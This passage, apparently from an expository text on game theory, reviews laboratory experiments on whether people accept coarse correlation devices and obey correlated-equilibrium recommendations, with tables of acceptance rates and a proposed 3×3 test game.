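When only one profile is individually rational, the Nash, correlated and coarse correlated sets all consist of that profile, so the choice among them makes no difference. The three sets can also coincide when more than one profile is individually rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all three contain only mutual defection, but an intermediary that can punish can sustain cooperation.

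### Would people accept the device?

Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, tested commitment in the laboratory with a version of the Moulin–Vial game that has a 5 in place of each 7. They recruited 264 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Lancaster University, and assigned each to one of seven treatments lasting 20 rounds. Each point was worth £1, and subjects received their earnings from two randomly chosen rounds.

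The device picked each diagonal cell with probability 1/3. In this version, each player expects 10/3 if both accept, while a player who refuses when the other accepts can expect at most 8/3. The Nash equilibrium payoff is 3. Subjects decided before the draw whether to let the computer choose for them. If only one accepted, the computer still drew that player's move from the device while the other chose freely, as the test for coarse correlated equilibrium assumes.

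In two other treatments, subjects faced the same payoffs without playing the game. They chose between a sure £3 and a lottery that paid £2, £3 or £5 with equal probability, either for themselves alone or for themselves and a partner.

| Treatment | Subjects | Individual acceptances | Pairs in which both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, new partner each round | 48 | 211 of 960 (22%) | 31 of 480 (6%) |
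| Device, same partner throughout | 24 | 83 of 480 (17%) | 22 of 240 (9%) |
| Device, four different games | 24 | 101 of 480 (21%) | 11 of 240 (5%) |
| Lottery for a pair | 24 | 317 of 480 (66%) | — |
| Lottery for oneself | 48 | 681 of 960 (71%) | — |

The individual rates give the fairest comparison, because a pair counts as accepting only if both players accept. Even so, subjects accepted the lottery about three times as often as the device. In the main treatment, both players refused in 305 of 480 pairs, and 238 of those pairs then played (top, left).

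### Would people follow recommendations?

Georgalos and colleagues also gave 48 subjects the same draws as recommendations they could ignore. When the device recommended (top, left), 145 of 163 pairs played it. When it recommended either of the other two cells, about two-thirds of the pairs played (top, left) anyway. Subjects usually obeyed when obeying was in both players' interest and did so much less often when it wasn't, as correlated equilibrium predicts. But (top, left) is also the only Nash equilibrium, and 90% of pairs in another treatment played it without any device, so the result can't distinguish correlated equilibrium from Nash equilibrium.

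Experiments with other games provide better evidence for correlation. Forges and Ray review several, mostly with 2×2 games such as Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes. In a Chicken experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from correlated equilibria and 53% of those from other devices. In an earlier experiment by Diego Moreno and John Wooders, three players could send one another messages before playing a version of matching pennies. Their play fitted a correlated equilibrium and clearly departed from Nash equilibrium.

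People don't follow recommendations as uniformly as the theory suggests. Bone and coauthors designed a Chicken game in which obeying either recommendation from a private device gains a player 3 on average. Subjects obeyed the more cautious recommendation 75% of the time and the other 65%. Anbarci and coauthors found that obedience falls as the recommended outcomes become more unequal. Duffy, Lai and Lim found that subjects coordinate better when the device names an action than when it sends a code with no fixed meaning, though in theory both kinds of message can sustain the same equilibria. Forges and Ray caution that disobedience is hard to interpret, because subjects may misunderstand the conditional probabilities, care about something besides expected payoffs or doubt that their partner is rational.

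### What the refusals show

The refusals are consistent with the coarse inequalities, which require only that accepting is best if the other player accepts. Refusing and playing (top, left) is also an equilibrium of the game that includes the device, and (top, left) is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the experiment is evidence against the assumption that players will accept any device that pays more than the Nash equilibrium.

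Refusing was also the better choice given what the others did. A subject who accepted while the partner refused and played left earned only 5/3 on average, instead of the 3 available from playing top. Accepting is therefore better only if the partner accepts with probability above 2/3. At the actual acceptance rate of about 22%, a subject would earn about 2.0 by accepting and 2.9 by refusing, if everyone who refuses plays the Nash strategy. Subjects accepted less often in later rounds, but were more likely to accept if their last opponent had done so, which suggests that beliefs about others mattered.

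Georgalos and colleagues favor an explanation based on risk dominance. In a game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player would choose if the opponent were equally likely to accept or refuse. With a threshold of 2/3, refusal is risk-dominant. But the explanation doesn't fit all four games they used. In one, the threshold is exactly 1/2, and in another, where the largest payoff is 13, it is 4/9, so accepting is risk-dominant. Acceptance was not significantly higher in either game. Only 24 subjects played these games, for five rounds each, so the comparison is weak, but other causes remain possible.

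Attitudes to risk can't explain the refusals, because most subjects accepted the lottery on its own. Dislike of unequal payoffs probably doesn't either, since they accepted it almost as often when it was for a pair. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2017), in *Coarse Correlation and Coordination in a Game*, an earlier version of the study, suggest that subjects may have distrusted the device's stated odds. If they treated all nine cells as equally likely, accepting would seem worth only 17/9. However, subjects had to answer questions about the device correctly before starting.

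The choice of game may also have worked against the device. It has an obvious pure Nash equilibrium that pays both players the same, so subjects had a safe and fair alternative. Moulin suggested testing a game without one:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **middle** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |

In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players use all three strategies with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 5/3. The device that picks each diagonal cell with probability 1/3 gives them 3 and 2. If one player accepts the device but the other refuses and plays the Nash equilibrium, the player who accepts still expects 5/3, the same as from refusing, so accepting carries none of the risk it had in the Lancaster experiment.
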